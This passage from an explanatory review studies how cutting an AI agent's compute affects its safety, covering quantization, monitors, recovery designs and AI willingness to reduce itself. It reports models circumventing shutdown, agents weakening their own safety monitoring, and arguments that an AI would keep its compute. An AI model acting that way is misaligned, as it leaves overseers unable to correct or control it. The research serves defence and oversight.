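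Kadadekar also measured truthfulness and bias. Across 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so no quality score could replace a safety test. Gentler methods did much less damage. In copies in the popular GGUF format with roughly four to eight bits per parameter, the refusal rate, as counted by an AI judge, changed by less than three points, although one of the four-bit copies failed the full safety review.

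### Why refusals can rise or fall

Rounding can make a model more or less compliant with harmful requests. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made four-bit copies of three models with three to four billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of a set of disguised harmful requests, and its four-bit copy with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it was not better at judging harm. For Qwen2.5-3B, rounding raised the share of harmful continuations from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent when the test supplied a cooperative opening to the reply. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change.

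Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the parameters, or replacing them with random noise, moved refusals up or down by a few points, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the effect. With the errors halved, Llama's general performance was almost unchanged, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often. The outcome therefore depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors, which differs between methods and models.

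Kadadekar's four-bit copies of a three-billion-parameter Llama model refused less, while Kaya's refused more. This may be because they were made with different rounding methods, and because Kaya's disguised requests were harder to recognise than Kadadekar's direct ones. The disagreement is a good reason not to predict one copy's behaviour from another's, even when both come from the same model.

Refusal is probably sensitive to a cut in capacity because the first few words of an answer determine whether the model refuses. A quality score averages over the whole answer, so a few slightly different words hardly affect it. If a model is about equally likely to refuse or comply with a request, a small change in its opening words can turn a refusal into full compliance.

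### Removing parameters

Pruning deletes parameters or sets them to zero, either individually or as whole neurons and layers. Developers usually run the model on sample text, estimate how much each part contributes to the output, and remove the parts that contribute least.

The choice of sample text could greatly affect safety. If the sample contains only ordinary questions, parts that mainly help the model refuse will look unimportant, and the method may remove them first. Including harmful requests would reduce this risk, but the result would still need testing, since Kaya's experiments show that the size of a change to the parameters does not predict its effect on refusals.

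Nvidia's nested models combine pruning with further training, but their scores don't measure refusals. The Qwen3 family gives a rough idea of how safety can change as models get smaller. With thinking off, the 8-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers 18.3 per cent of the time, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model did so 47.1 per cent of the time. Alibaba trained these as separate models, so a pruned copy of the larger one might do better or worse. Still, the gap between sizes is far larger than the effect of switching thinking on or off.

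### Testing every reduced mode

An operator who has tested only the full system does not know how its reduced modes behave. Three levels of reasoning, three levels of precision and three model sizes make 27 combinations, so it is more practical to define two or three reduced modes in advance, test each one thoroughly and make the others unavailable.

The tests should cover openly harmful requests, requests whose harm the model has to infer, hidden instructions and stop commands. They should also include harmless requests, because a mode that refuses everything would otherwise look safe.

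Testers have to confirm that the reduction is in force. Gray Swan, the company that ran two of Anthropic's prompt-injection tests, found that its earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had thinking switched on because a default setting had changed. Those runs therefore gave no evidence about how the model behaves with thinking off.

Testers also need to know how much results vary by chance. Kaya's eight-bit copies perform almost exactly like the originals, but the verdict changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, with no clear change in the overall rate of compliance. A single prompt that starts to fail after a cut is therefore weak evidence, and testers should compare rates over hundreds of prompts.

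Switching to a fallback model is another way of running in a reduced mode. In the stronger of the two coding tests, Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to prevent misuse by the user, sent about 64 per cent of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the switch made the agent easier for an outsider to hijack. The comparison overstates the difference, because Gray Swan had trained its attack program against earlier Claude models, and Opus 4.8 did as well as Fable 5.1 on a separate set of 1,804 known attacks. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall with its fallbacks than without them, because the older models answered some requests that the newer one would have refused.

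### Separate compute for monitors and stop controls

If a cut in capacity can weaken a model's own caution, the systems that monitor it should not lose capacity at the same time. When a monitor and an agent share a chip, a cut could slow the monitor more, because monitors mostly read while agents spend much of their time writing. In the Princeton simulations, the deepest cut in cache size shown slowed reading by 80 per cent and writing by only 3 per cent.

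Suppose a monitor can read 6,000 tokens a second and an agent writes 1,300. If a cut in capacity reduces the monitor to 1,200 and the agent to about 1,260, the monitor falls behind by about 60 tokens every second, even though the operator made the cut to gain control.

Reserving compute for a monitor can add little to the total. A 7-billion-parameter monitor that reads everything a 70-billion-parameter agent writes adds about 10 per cent to the operations, assuming two operations per parameter per token. If the operator then cuts the agent to a fifth of its speed but leaves the monitor's compute unchanged, the monitor can use five times as much compute on each token the agent writes. The agent must have no access to this reserve, which would otherwise become its spare capacity.

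Anthropic's results give some support to a separate detection layer. Its prompt-injection probes check what an agent's tools return before the agent acts on it. With thinking off, the probes cut the stronger attack program's success rate against Opus 5 from 84.94 to 17.00 per cent. They helped Sonnet 5 much less, cutting the rate only from 40.30 to 37.51 per cent, so a detector that works well with one model needs to be tested again with another. Zaremba and colleagues suggest a simpler monitor that flags unusually short reasoning, since some attacks work by getting the model to reason less. For a model in a low-effort mode, the operator would have to reset the monitor's threshold to keep it from flagging almost everything.

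Stop controls must also keep working when capacity is cut. A stop command sent as text works only if the model processes it and then follows it. A control on another machine that ends the program or cuts its network connection doesn't depend on the model's response, so it works equally well at any capacity.

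## Getting back to full capacity safely

A temporary reduction needs a planned ending. Engineers who build aircraft and robots have worked on this for decades, because their machines also have to switch to a simpler mode when something goes wrong and return to normal later. A good reduced mode has a list of what the machine may still do and set conditions for entering and leaving the mode. Operators of AI agents can adopt much of this approach, though they have no equivalent of the physics that engineers use to calculate how close an aircraft is to losing control.

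### A simple controller behind a complex one

In 2001, Lui Sha described an influential design called the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple, verified one. According to Crenshaw (2008), one of Sha's doctoral students, the system keeps the safety of the simple controller and gains the features of the complex one.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces the idea with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is always correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or change any item. A short check then confirms that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, and the slow program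 limits how bad the performance can get.

A moving machine is harder, because a monitor often can't tell whether a steering command is the right one. Simplex asks an easier question, which is whether the machine would still be within its stability margin after carrying out the command. It works in a loop:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state the machine would be in afterwards.
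3. If the simple controller could keep the machine stable from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. If there is any doubt, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

Write *x* for the present state, *u* for the proposed command, *f*(*x*, *u*) for the predicted next state, and *R* for the set of states from which the simple controller can recover. The monitor accepts the command only if

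*f*(*x*, *u*) ∈ *R*

The switch therefore has to come well before an accident. Suppose a warehouse robot is heading for a wall at 4 metres per second, and its simple controller can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The robot needs 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the robot can travel 2 metres between checks. So the simple controller has to take over at least 6 metres from the wall, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

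Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the much simpler control laws of the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

Sha lists three things that engineers have to verify: the complex program can't corrupt the simple one, the simple one always runs on time, and it works correctly despite the expected faults. An AI agent that can edit the files of its simple fallback program breaks the first condition. A fallback that shares a throttled chip with the agent may not run on time. A weaker language model can't meet the third condition, because nobody can prove how it will behave, and some reduced copies refuse fewer harmful requests than the originals. An agent's fallback may therefore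 have to be an ordinary program, such as a short script that finishes or undoes the current database operation and closes the connection.

The set *R* is also harder to define for an agent. A database change is recoverable if the database keeps the previous version, but a sent email or the deletion of an only copy is not. A monitor could let the agent make recoverable changes freely and hold everything else for approval. That covers single actions, but a series of individually recoverable changes can still have a combined effect that nobody can undo.

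Simplex gives more detail about switching to the simple controller than about switching back. Many systems of this kind switch only once and stay under the simple controller after the danger has passed, which can delay or end the mission.

### Weakening a requirement and strengthening it again

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) treats reduction and return as a single problem. The system weakens one of its stated requirements as little as necessary when conditions get worse, and strengthens that requirement as far as it can when they improve.

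One example is an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline. Normally it must regain sight of the pipe within 5 seconds of losing it. In murky water it may need to descend more slowly, so the system can relax the limit to as much as 15 seconds, the longest time its designers would accept. If 7 seconds is enough, the system sets the limit at 7. When the water clears, the system tightens the limit again, but only to 5 seconds, because a stricter limit brings no further benefit.

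Chu and Garlan compare requirements by the smallest margin between the vehicle's behaviour and the required limit. Suppose the vehicle must keep its thrust above 100 newtons, and a fault reduces the thrust from 110 to 80. The margin is 80 − 100 = −20, so the vehicle has broken the requirement. Lowering the threshold to 70 would make the margin +10, which weakens the requirement by 10 − (−20) = 30. An optimiser searches for the smallest weakening that lets the vehicle satisfy the requirement and, after a repair, for the largest strengthening that still does.

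In principle, the system should weaken a requirement when the environment could make every available response fail. Checking for this constantly could take too much computation, so the prototype waits for particular events, such as a failed thruster or clearer water. In 100 simulated scenarios, it satisfied its requirements better overall than an established method did. But it responds only to changes its designers thought to list, which is a serious limitation for an AI agent, whose failures are harder to list in advance.

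An operator who throttles an agent could apply the same method to the agent's deadline. The agent might be allowed up to 40 hours to move the hospital's records, instead of 10. The operator should not allow a weaker version of the requirement that every record arrives exactly once, or of the agent's safety behaviour. Otherwise an optimiser looking for the easiest way to keep going could sacrifice accuracy or safety instead of speed.

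*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) shows how easily a system can give up more than it needs to. The paper studies a circuit that decides which of two devices may use a shared data channel. The circuit's designers assumed that nobody would ever switch it off. When that assumption failed, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the guarantee that neither device gets access while the circuit is off. Georgescu and colleagues point out that the designers could keep every guarantee by assuming only that the circuit always comes back on eventually. Similarly, the hospital's agent should first allow more time for each step, and give up a promise about the records only if that isn't enough.

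### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The reduced mode can't always be a full stop. For example, a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person may fall or drop what it holds if it stops at once. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by SparkLab and four universities, says the safest response depends on the task and the robot's body. The robot might retreat in a controlled way, set the load down or hand control to a person.

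According to the survey, a reduced mode must also have an explicit boundary. A robot that runs its normal mode with worse performance would still attempt tasks it can no longer do safely. A robot with a failing camera should stop using the skills that depend on the camera, even if it could still perform some of them.

Throttling a robot for safety might cause a collision. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes how an overheating processor slows itself down, which leaves less computation for urgent decisions. In one hypothetical case, a controller that should update every 10 milliseconds updates only every 100, so an arm moving at 2 metres per second would travel 20 centimetres between updates instead of 2.

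Both works broadly require evidence that the cause of the reduction has gone before the robot resumes normal operation. The survey adds that someone must renew the robot's authority and that automatic recovery attempts need a limit, since each one can add wear or delay.

Stopping an office agent abruptly can leave a transfer half finished, but it may still be right if the agent is about to do something irreversible. Engineers can reduce the risk of half-finished work by dividing it into units that the database itself either completes or undoes. Operators can then stop the agent at any moment without trusting it to clean up.

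### What has to survive a reduction

An agent consists of more than its model. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) also includes the agent's current position in the task, the files it has produced, its memories, its history and the results of earlier checks, and notes that these can be inconsistent. Four things matter most for a temporary cut in capacity.

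| What must survive | Effect of a throttle | Effect of switching to a smaller model | What to check before return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | None | None, if the operator keeps the full set | The file is identical to the original |
| Working context | Stays in memory | The smaller model has to process the text again and may have room for less of it | The original instructions are still there |
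| Stored memory, such as notes kept between sessions | None directly | The smaller model may add mistaken notes | Which model wrote each new note |
| Unfinished actions in the world | They may time out or finish late | The smaller model may not know about them | The state of every outside system the agent has changed |

The weights are the easiest to protect, because an operator can compare two files exactly. Stored memory is easier to overlook. If a weaker model writes notes overnight, the full model will read them in the morning and may treat them as its own conclusions. Unfinished actions are the hardest, because they are in systems the operator may not control.

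### A database half moved

Suppose an agent is moving a million patient records to a new database in 1,000 batches of 1,000. For each batch, it copies the records, checks the copies, and marks the originals as moved. At full speed, a batch takes 36 seconds, including 18 for the check, so the job takes ten hours. After batch 500, a monitor reports something odd, and the operators throttle the agent to a fifth of full speed.

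The old database closes any connection that stays idle for a minute. The agent copies batch 501, but the check now takes 90 seconds. By the time it finishes, the connection has closed and the agent can't mark the batch as moved. It reports the error and waits. Two hours later, the operators trace the alarm to a harmless cause and restore full speed. In the meantime, a doctor has lowered the dose of a patient whose record is in batch 501. The doctor made the change in the old database, which the hospital is still using.

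The model's weights are unchanged and its context is intact. But the new database contains batch 501, the old one lists it as not yet moved, and the dose differs between the two.

If the operators reset the agent to its last saved state, after batch 500, it will have no record of copying batch 501 and will copy it again. Every patient in the batch may then have each prescription listed twice. If they keep its context, which includes the record of that copy, the agent may skip the batch and leave the old, higher dose in the new database. Either error can occur even when the operators have restored the model correctly.

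*Physical AI* describes the same danger in a laboratory. If a robot dispenses a dose but the confirmation gets lost, repeating the command can double the dose. The monograph recommends recording progress as verified physical outcomes and comparing that record with the actual scene before issuing any new command. It also warns that restoring old software does not recover a spilled sample.

At the hospital, the agent has to compare batch 501 in both databases, correct the dose, and only then mark the batch as moved. Engineers can prevent the duplicates by giving every record a unique number and setting the new database to reject repeated numbers. They could also lengthen the connection limit before closing the throttle, but neither measure would catch the changed dose.

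### Choosing where to resume

The newest saved state is not always the right one to restore. Zhang and Liu give the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check, and then crashes. A system that restores the newest version would start from the rejected edit. The agent might later repair the edit and produce a good document, in which case a test of the final result would not reveal that the system had restored the wrong version.

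They therefore propose that a system choose the saved state and the next action together, and refuse to continue if no permitted pair exists. In the hospital example, the state saved after batch 500 is sound. The agent can't safely copy batch 501 from there, but it can safely compare that batch in both databases. If it can't read one of the databases, it should wait for a person.

Zhang and Liu also record the agent's actions in a ledger stored outside the state that a rollback restores. A reset agent would then find batch 501 in the ledger, even though its own context ended at batch 500. The ledger also needs protection from the agent, which could otherwise edit it to hide what it did.

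The experiments covered only four scripted cases and 20 pairs of file-editing tests, and the rules for acceptable states were supplied in advance. They show that a bad restart can go unnoticed when the agent still completes its task, but not how often deployed agents make that mistake.

### Sudden and gradual decline

Someone or something has to decide when the reduced mode begins. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule called TRAP that raises and lowers an agent's authority, which in practice could mean the actions it may take without approval. An operator could attach compute limits to the same levels. At each interval, TRAP calculates

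score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

where trust, stability and risk each run from 0 to 1. The score corresponds to one of six levels, from 0 to 5, with boundaries at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80.

The rule lowers authority quickly and restores it slowly. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one interval, authority falls at once to the level that the new score supports. To rise by one level, the agent needs three consecutive scores at least 0.05 above the boundary. For example, an agent at level 3 whose score falls from 0.60 to 0.29 drops to level 1 immediately. Getting back to level 3 takes at least six intervals, three with scores of 0.40 or more and then three with scores of 0.55 or more.

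Shihab and colleagues ran TRAP on 100 simulated histories, each with 20 intervals of poor conditions, and counted the intervals in which the agent had more authority than its score supported. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule that needed three consecutive readings to raise or lower the agent's authority.

| How the decline arrived | Excess authority under TRAP | Under the symmetric rule | With a fixed level |
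|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.81 intervals | 9.79 | 19.85 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.92 | 10.12 | 19.05 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.15 | 10.28 | 17.89 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.89 | 9.85 | 15.41 |

TRAP responded almost perfectly to a sudden decline and hardly at all to a gradual one. The total fall in the score averaged about 0.31 in every case, so a decline spread over five intervals lowered it by only about 0.06 per interval, too little to trigger the rule. At the two slowest rates, TRAP did slightly worse than a rule that never changed the level, because it had raised a few agents' authority before the decline began. The excess authority was smaller in the slowest case only because the score took longer to fall below the level the agent already had.

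This flaw in one rule looks simple to fix. TRAP could also step down whenever the score stays below the lower boundary of the agent's current level, however slowly it fell. Shihab and colleagues suggest this but haven't tested it. The robotics survey also recommends watching for gradual signs, such as repeated replanning or more frequent human corrections, even when no single event counts as a failure.

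The histories were synthetic, and no AI agent took part. The excess is also relative to TRAP's own score, so the test would not detect an error in that score.

### Why the two thresholds should differ

Suppose a reduction costs £1,000 an hour in delayed work, and a faulty agent at full capacity would do £100,000 of damage an hour. If switching were free, the operators should reduce the agent whenever the chance of a fault exceeded

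1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1 per cent

and restore it whenever the chance fell below that. But a monitor's estimate might wander between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent all night, and the agent would switch back and forth each time. Every switch can close a connection or leave another batch half moved. If the operators step down at 1 per cent and return only after an hour below 0.5, small fluctuations no longer matter.

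Normal readings in the reduced mode are weak evidence that it is safe to return to full capacity. If a harm needs 60 units of compute and the agent has only 20, it won't cause the harm whether or not it is faulty. Its good behaviour shows that the reduction is working, but is little evidence of what would happen at the full 100 units. The return requires other evidence, such as a repaired component, an explanation of the original alarm, or a test of the full system in isolation.

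TRAP's results show the danger of restoring authority based on a score alone. After conditions began to improve, TRAP first raised authority after an average of 10.7 intervals, compared with 17.1 for the symmetric rule. However, on average about 56 per cent of its increases came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48 per cent for the symmetric rule. The experiment used 0.60 only as a reference point, but an operator who cares about trust should still make it a separate condition, so that a fall in risk can't make up for low trust.

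The agent can also return to full capacity in stages. In the earlier example, the task needs 20 units of compute, the harm needs 60 and the full system has 100. Software could raise the agent from 20 units to 50 after a calm period, because 50 is still too little to cause the harm. Raising it to 60 or more should require evidence that the cause of the reduction has gone.

### The cost of switching back and forth

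Repeated reductions might leave a burden that grows each time. Ziegler (2026), in *Intermittent Control Is Not Diluted Control*, tested this in a small simulated agent whose controller tries to hold its internal uncertainty near a target while random disturbances push it away. The controller acts before each disturbance in anticipatory mode, but can act only afterwards in reactive mode. Ziegler measured how hard the controller had to work.

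The average effort was 0.063 with constant anticipation and 0.071 when the agent had lost anticipation permanently. An agent that spends half its time in each mode should therefore need about 0.067, the midpoint. Ziegler expected it to need more, because damage from the reactive periods might carry over. It needed about half a per cent less than the midpoint under all 13 switching schedules, with 1,000 runs of each. Between 61 and 68 per cent of runs were below the midpoint.

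The anticipatory periods may stop the burden from building up, or effort may not rise linearly with the share of time spent reacting. Ziegler says the experiment can't separate these explanations. The saving faded in settings where the two modes needed nearly the same effort.

This is mildly reassuring, because the hidden drawback that Ziegler expected did not appear. But the agent was a mathematical model with no tasks or tools, and the experiment varied the timing of its controller's actions, not the amount of compute it had. Operators can't use the result to decide how often to throttle a language model, and the half-moved database is more likely to cause trouble.

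### Who should approve the return

The agent shouldn't approve its own return to full capacity, because a fault in its judgement may be the reason for the reduction. Approval then has to come from automatic rules or from people outside the agent.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) combines human and automatic control of an agent's authority. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets a ceiling on its authority. Below that ceiling, software lowers the agent's authority when the evidence supporting it lapses and can raise it again when new evidence arrives, but no evidence can raise it above the ceiling. For throttling, the responsible organisation could lower the ceiling from 100 units to 50 after a serious alarm, so that only a deliberate decision could restore the other 50.

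Shajari's design also stops an agent from using approvals it received before a reduction. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. If the agent gets permission to place a trade under version 41 and its trading limit shrinks before the order goes out, the version becomes 42. A gate in front of the trading system then rejects the order, and the agent has to ask again. Shajari tested this only for trading, with a simulated broker.

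The hospital needs the same protection. Suppose that while the agent was on schedule, managers approved a command to switch every clinic to the new database at 7 a.m. If throttling then set the agent back two hours, half the records might still be missing at 7. The approval should expire when the agent is throttled, and restoring the agent to full speed should not reinstate it.

Some returns to full capacity don't need a manager's approval. Users of Fable can switch back to it themselves after a fallback, which is reasonable because the classifiers still check what Fable reads next. For an agent with access to patient records, the approver should be someone who can see the agent's ledger and, ideally, isn't responsible for meeting its deadline. The robotics survey warns that human control is only nominal if the person lacks the information, training or time to use it. An approver called at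 night needs to know what triggered the alarm, what shows that the cause has gone, and which actions are unfinished. If nobody can answer those questions, the agent should stay in its reduced mode until morning.

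## Whether an AI could and would reduce itself

Operators have to notice that something is wrong before they throttle an agent. The agent sometimes has information they lack, such as a nonsensical instruction it found in a file, so it would be useful if it could reduce its own compute. To do that, it would have to judge how much compute it can spare, keep to the smaller amount, and be willing to give up the rest. Researchers have measured the first two abilities in some detail. Work on willingness is mostly theoretical, and there seem to be no published experiments in which a model could choose to give up compute for safety.

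### Keeping to a budget

Asking a model to think less works poorly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems and a target for the number of tokens to spend on reasoning. The model used 433 tokens when the target was 256, and 735 when it was 1,024. It seems to have used roughly as many tokens as the problems needed, regardless of the target, and its accuracy hardly changed.

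Training works much better. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) took a model with 1.5 billion parameters and added an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem it trained on. They then rewarded each answer with

reward = (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |target − tokens used|

A correct answer that misses the target length by 1,000 tokens scores 0.7, and a wrong answer scores zero even if its length is exactly right. After training, the average length on mathematics tests was within about 3 per cent of the target, but this was partly because answers that were too long offset answers that were too short. Single answers typically missed the target by about 18 per cent, which further training cut to 10 per cent. On subjects outside the training, the average length was off by 21 per cent for science and legal reasoning and by 41 per cent for general knowledge.

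This reward also encourages the model to use its full target on easy problems. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained another version that treats the target as a maximum, which suits a compute limit better. But they deliberately rewarded correct answers that ran slightly over the limit more than wrong ones, so the model learned to balance staying within the limit against getting the answer right.

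Software outside the model has to enforce any strict limit on its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) found that programming models did not reliably keep to a token budget stated in the prompt, whereas cutting off the reasoning and forcing an answer gave more direct control. In most of the models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then began to level off. A cutoff beyond that point therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, though no single budget suited every model.

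### Choosing the budget

A system that reduces itself also has to choose the size of the reduction, and current models are bad at estimating what a task will cost them. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, gave 20 models sets of about 30 problems and a token budget. In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had needed to attempt every problem in the set. Before starting, the model had to list which problems it would attempt, in what order, and with how many tokens each. The score was

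efficiency = (plan's points − random order's points) ÷ (best possible points − random order's points)

so 1 is a perfect plan and 0 is no better than chance. When the token allocations were only advisory, the average efficiency was 0.10. When they were binding, so that a problem earned nothing if its allocation was too small, the average fell to −0.60. Splitting the same budget equally among the problems the model had picked would have recovered more than half of that drop. The plans were usually worse than random even when every problem was one the model had already solved.

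The binding test is a little unfair, because Al Nazi and Roy Dipta compared each allocation with the length of an earlier answer instead of running the model under the new limit. A model trained like L1 might have shortened its reasoning to fit. Still, a model that cannot estimate *T*, the least compute its task needs, cannot work out how much of its compute is spare.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found a similar weakness in models that choose their own reasoning effort. Models that picked a level from the task description did no better overall than random choice. A simpler policy starts every task at the lowest effort and retries at the highest only if an outside check finds the answer wrong. For all eight models, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. Claude Sonnet 5's score on TerminalBench rose from 76.1 to 83.0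 per cent while its cost fell by 8.7 per cent, although some of the gain must come from the second attempt.

This policy is close to what a cautious operator would want, since the system runs in a reduced mode by default and an external check determines when it gets more compute. But the check tests only whether the task succeeded, so an agent that failed because of faulty judgement would also get more compute.

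Lower effort doesn't always save compute, either. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls on tasks it could solve at every setting, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and the job cost 4.58 times as much. A system that reduces itself therefore needs a limit on compute for the whole job, not just for each step.

Some of these failures may result from how models are trained. Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained a model to begin each response by choosing no, short or long reasoning. The model stayed close to its original accuracy on a competition mathematics test, and it used 76 per cent fewer tokens on easier problems. This is good evidence that a model can learn to use less compute when a problem is easy, but nobody has shown that a model can learn to do so when its own behaviour looks dangerous.

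### Using less and losing access

A model that chooses short reasoning for one request uses less compute without losing access to any, so it can choose long reasoning for the next request. If a fault appears a minute later, the model can still use all 100 of its units.

To bind itself, the system has to hand control to something it can't override, much as a person might give their car keys to a friend before drinking. For example, an agent could ask the software that allocates chips to lower its limit to 20 units. The software would accept the agent's requests to lower the limit, but would accept requests to raise it only from another source. A throttle built into the chip could serve the same purpose.

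In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. This is a good reason to keep limits where a system can't change them.

An AI's willingness to reduce itself matters mainly for reductions it can't undo at will. Even a system with bad goals would think only briefly about an easy problem, because doing so doesn't limit what it can do later. It may be less willing to give up access to compute, because it might want that compute back.

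### Why a system might keep its compute

According to a well-known argument, an AI that gave up compute would have a reason to take it back, whatever its goal. In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued that any efficient goal-directed system would tend to develop four subgoals, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises as becoming more efficient, protecting its goal from change, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. Nobody has to program these in. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the standard example of an agent that only calculates digits of pi, which has a reason to acquire unlimited resources because more resources would let it calculate more digits.

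The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the part about shutdown by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. This applies only weakly to a reduction, since a robot with a fifth of its compute may still be able to fetch the coffee. The part about resources applies directly, because even if 20 units of compute are enough for the job, 100 units finish it sooner and leave more spare if something goes wrong. A system that cares only about finishing the job would therefore have little reason to fear a cut, but it would usually have some reason to prefer keeping its compute.

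Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, returns to the coffee example and notes that Russell's claim covers "more or less" any objective. One exception is the objective of being switched off. Conitzer suggests making this the AI's main goal and giving it useful work as a secondary one. The designers would put the off switch behind a barrier that only a dangerously capable AI could get through. A weaker AI would be unable to reach the switch and would do the useful work instead. For instance, the designers could set up a web page that switches the AI off when it visits. If the AI gained unrestricted internet access, which would be dangerous, it could immediately use that access to switch itself off.

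Conitzer acknowledges several difficulties. The AI might delay its shutdown while it prepared, or first build other AIs to make sure it stayed off. A language model with a general instruction to complete all its tasks might finish its secondary task before shutting down. The designers would also have to anticipate every dangerous ability and give each one its own route to the switch.

Giving an AI the goal of entering a reduced mode looks worse than giving it the goal of shutting itself down. Conitzer argues that the shutdown button has to actually shut the AI down, because otherwise the AI could keep acting after pressing it, perhaps gathering resources to make sure the button had worked. A reduced AI would keep acting, and if its main goal were to have only 20 units of compute, it might use them to stop anyone from ever restoring the other 80.

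The resource argument also has serious gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a system can have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against resisting. Showing that compute helps with one goal doesn't show that the system will resist losing it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges a group of mathematical results often cited in support of the argument. These results suggest that many agents tend to keep their options open, but the paper objects that further argument is needed to show that this leads to harmful resource-gathering. An agent could keep its options open for a harmless purpose, such as saving whales.

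If the main worry is that an AI system tends to keep its options open, the system should resist a temporary cut in compute less than a permanent one, because it can expect to get most of its options back. This is an inference, and it depends on the system believing that its operators will restore the compute.

The experiments closest to self-reduction are about shutdown. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered more problems in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions said that shutdown took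 priority over everything else. Researchers at Google DeepMind later got three leading models to stop resisting entirely by explaining exactly how to let the shutdown happen.

These models mostly complied once the request was clear, which is encouraging. But the task was harmless and the models had little at stake. The experiments also tested only whether models obey a request, which is easier than deciding to step down without one.

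### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a system would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much the action is worth to a person. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing the person.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.

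The robot is trying to get the best result for the person. If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other choices. When the action is good, the person allows it and the robot loses nothing by having waited. When the action is bad, the person switches the robot off, and the result is 0 instead of a loss. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two choices, is

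gain = the smaller of (chance of benefit × average benefit) and (chance of harm × average harm)

The robot benefits from letting the person decide whether to switch it off whenever it thinks its plan could turn out well or badly, because the person's choice carries information. If the person presses the switch, the plan was probably bad, whereas the robot would learn nothing about its plan if lightning cut the power.

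A robot that is already certain what a person wants has nothing to learn from that person's decisions. If it also expects the person to make mistakes, it does better by ignoring those decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

### Full or reduced capacity

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only on and off, but their reasoning extends to a choice between full and reduced capacity. The extension and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from their paper. Suppose a system at full capacity is worth 10 to its operators if it is sound and −30 if it is faulty, and the system estimates an 80 per cent chance that it is sound. Reduced capacity is worth 3 in either case. Full capacity is then worth, on average,

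0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

so a system deciding alone does best to step down, for 3. If its only alternative were to switch off, for 0, it would do better to stay at full capacity and accept a one-in-five chance of disaster. A reduced mode that still does useful work therefore gives a well-meaning system a reason to step down that a bare off switch doesn't.

The system does better still by deferring to an overseer who knows whether it is sound. The overseer allows full capacity when it is safe and chooses reduced capacity otherwise, which is worth

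0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6

The gain from deferring is 5.6. The formula from the original game gives the same answer if stepping down is given a value of zero. Full capacity is then worth 7 or −33, and the smaller of 0.8 × 7 and 0.2 × 33 is 5.6.

Now suppose the system is more confident, or the overseer sometimes makes the wrong choice. If *p* is the system's estimate of the chance that it is sound and *e* is the overseer's error rate, deferring is worth

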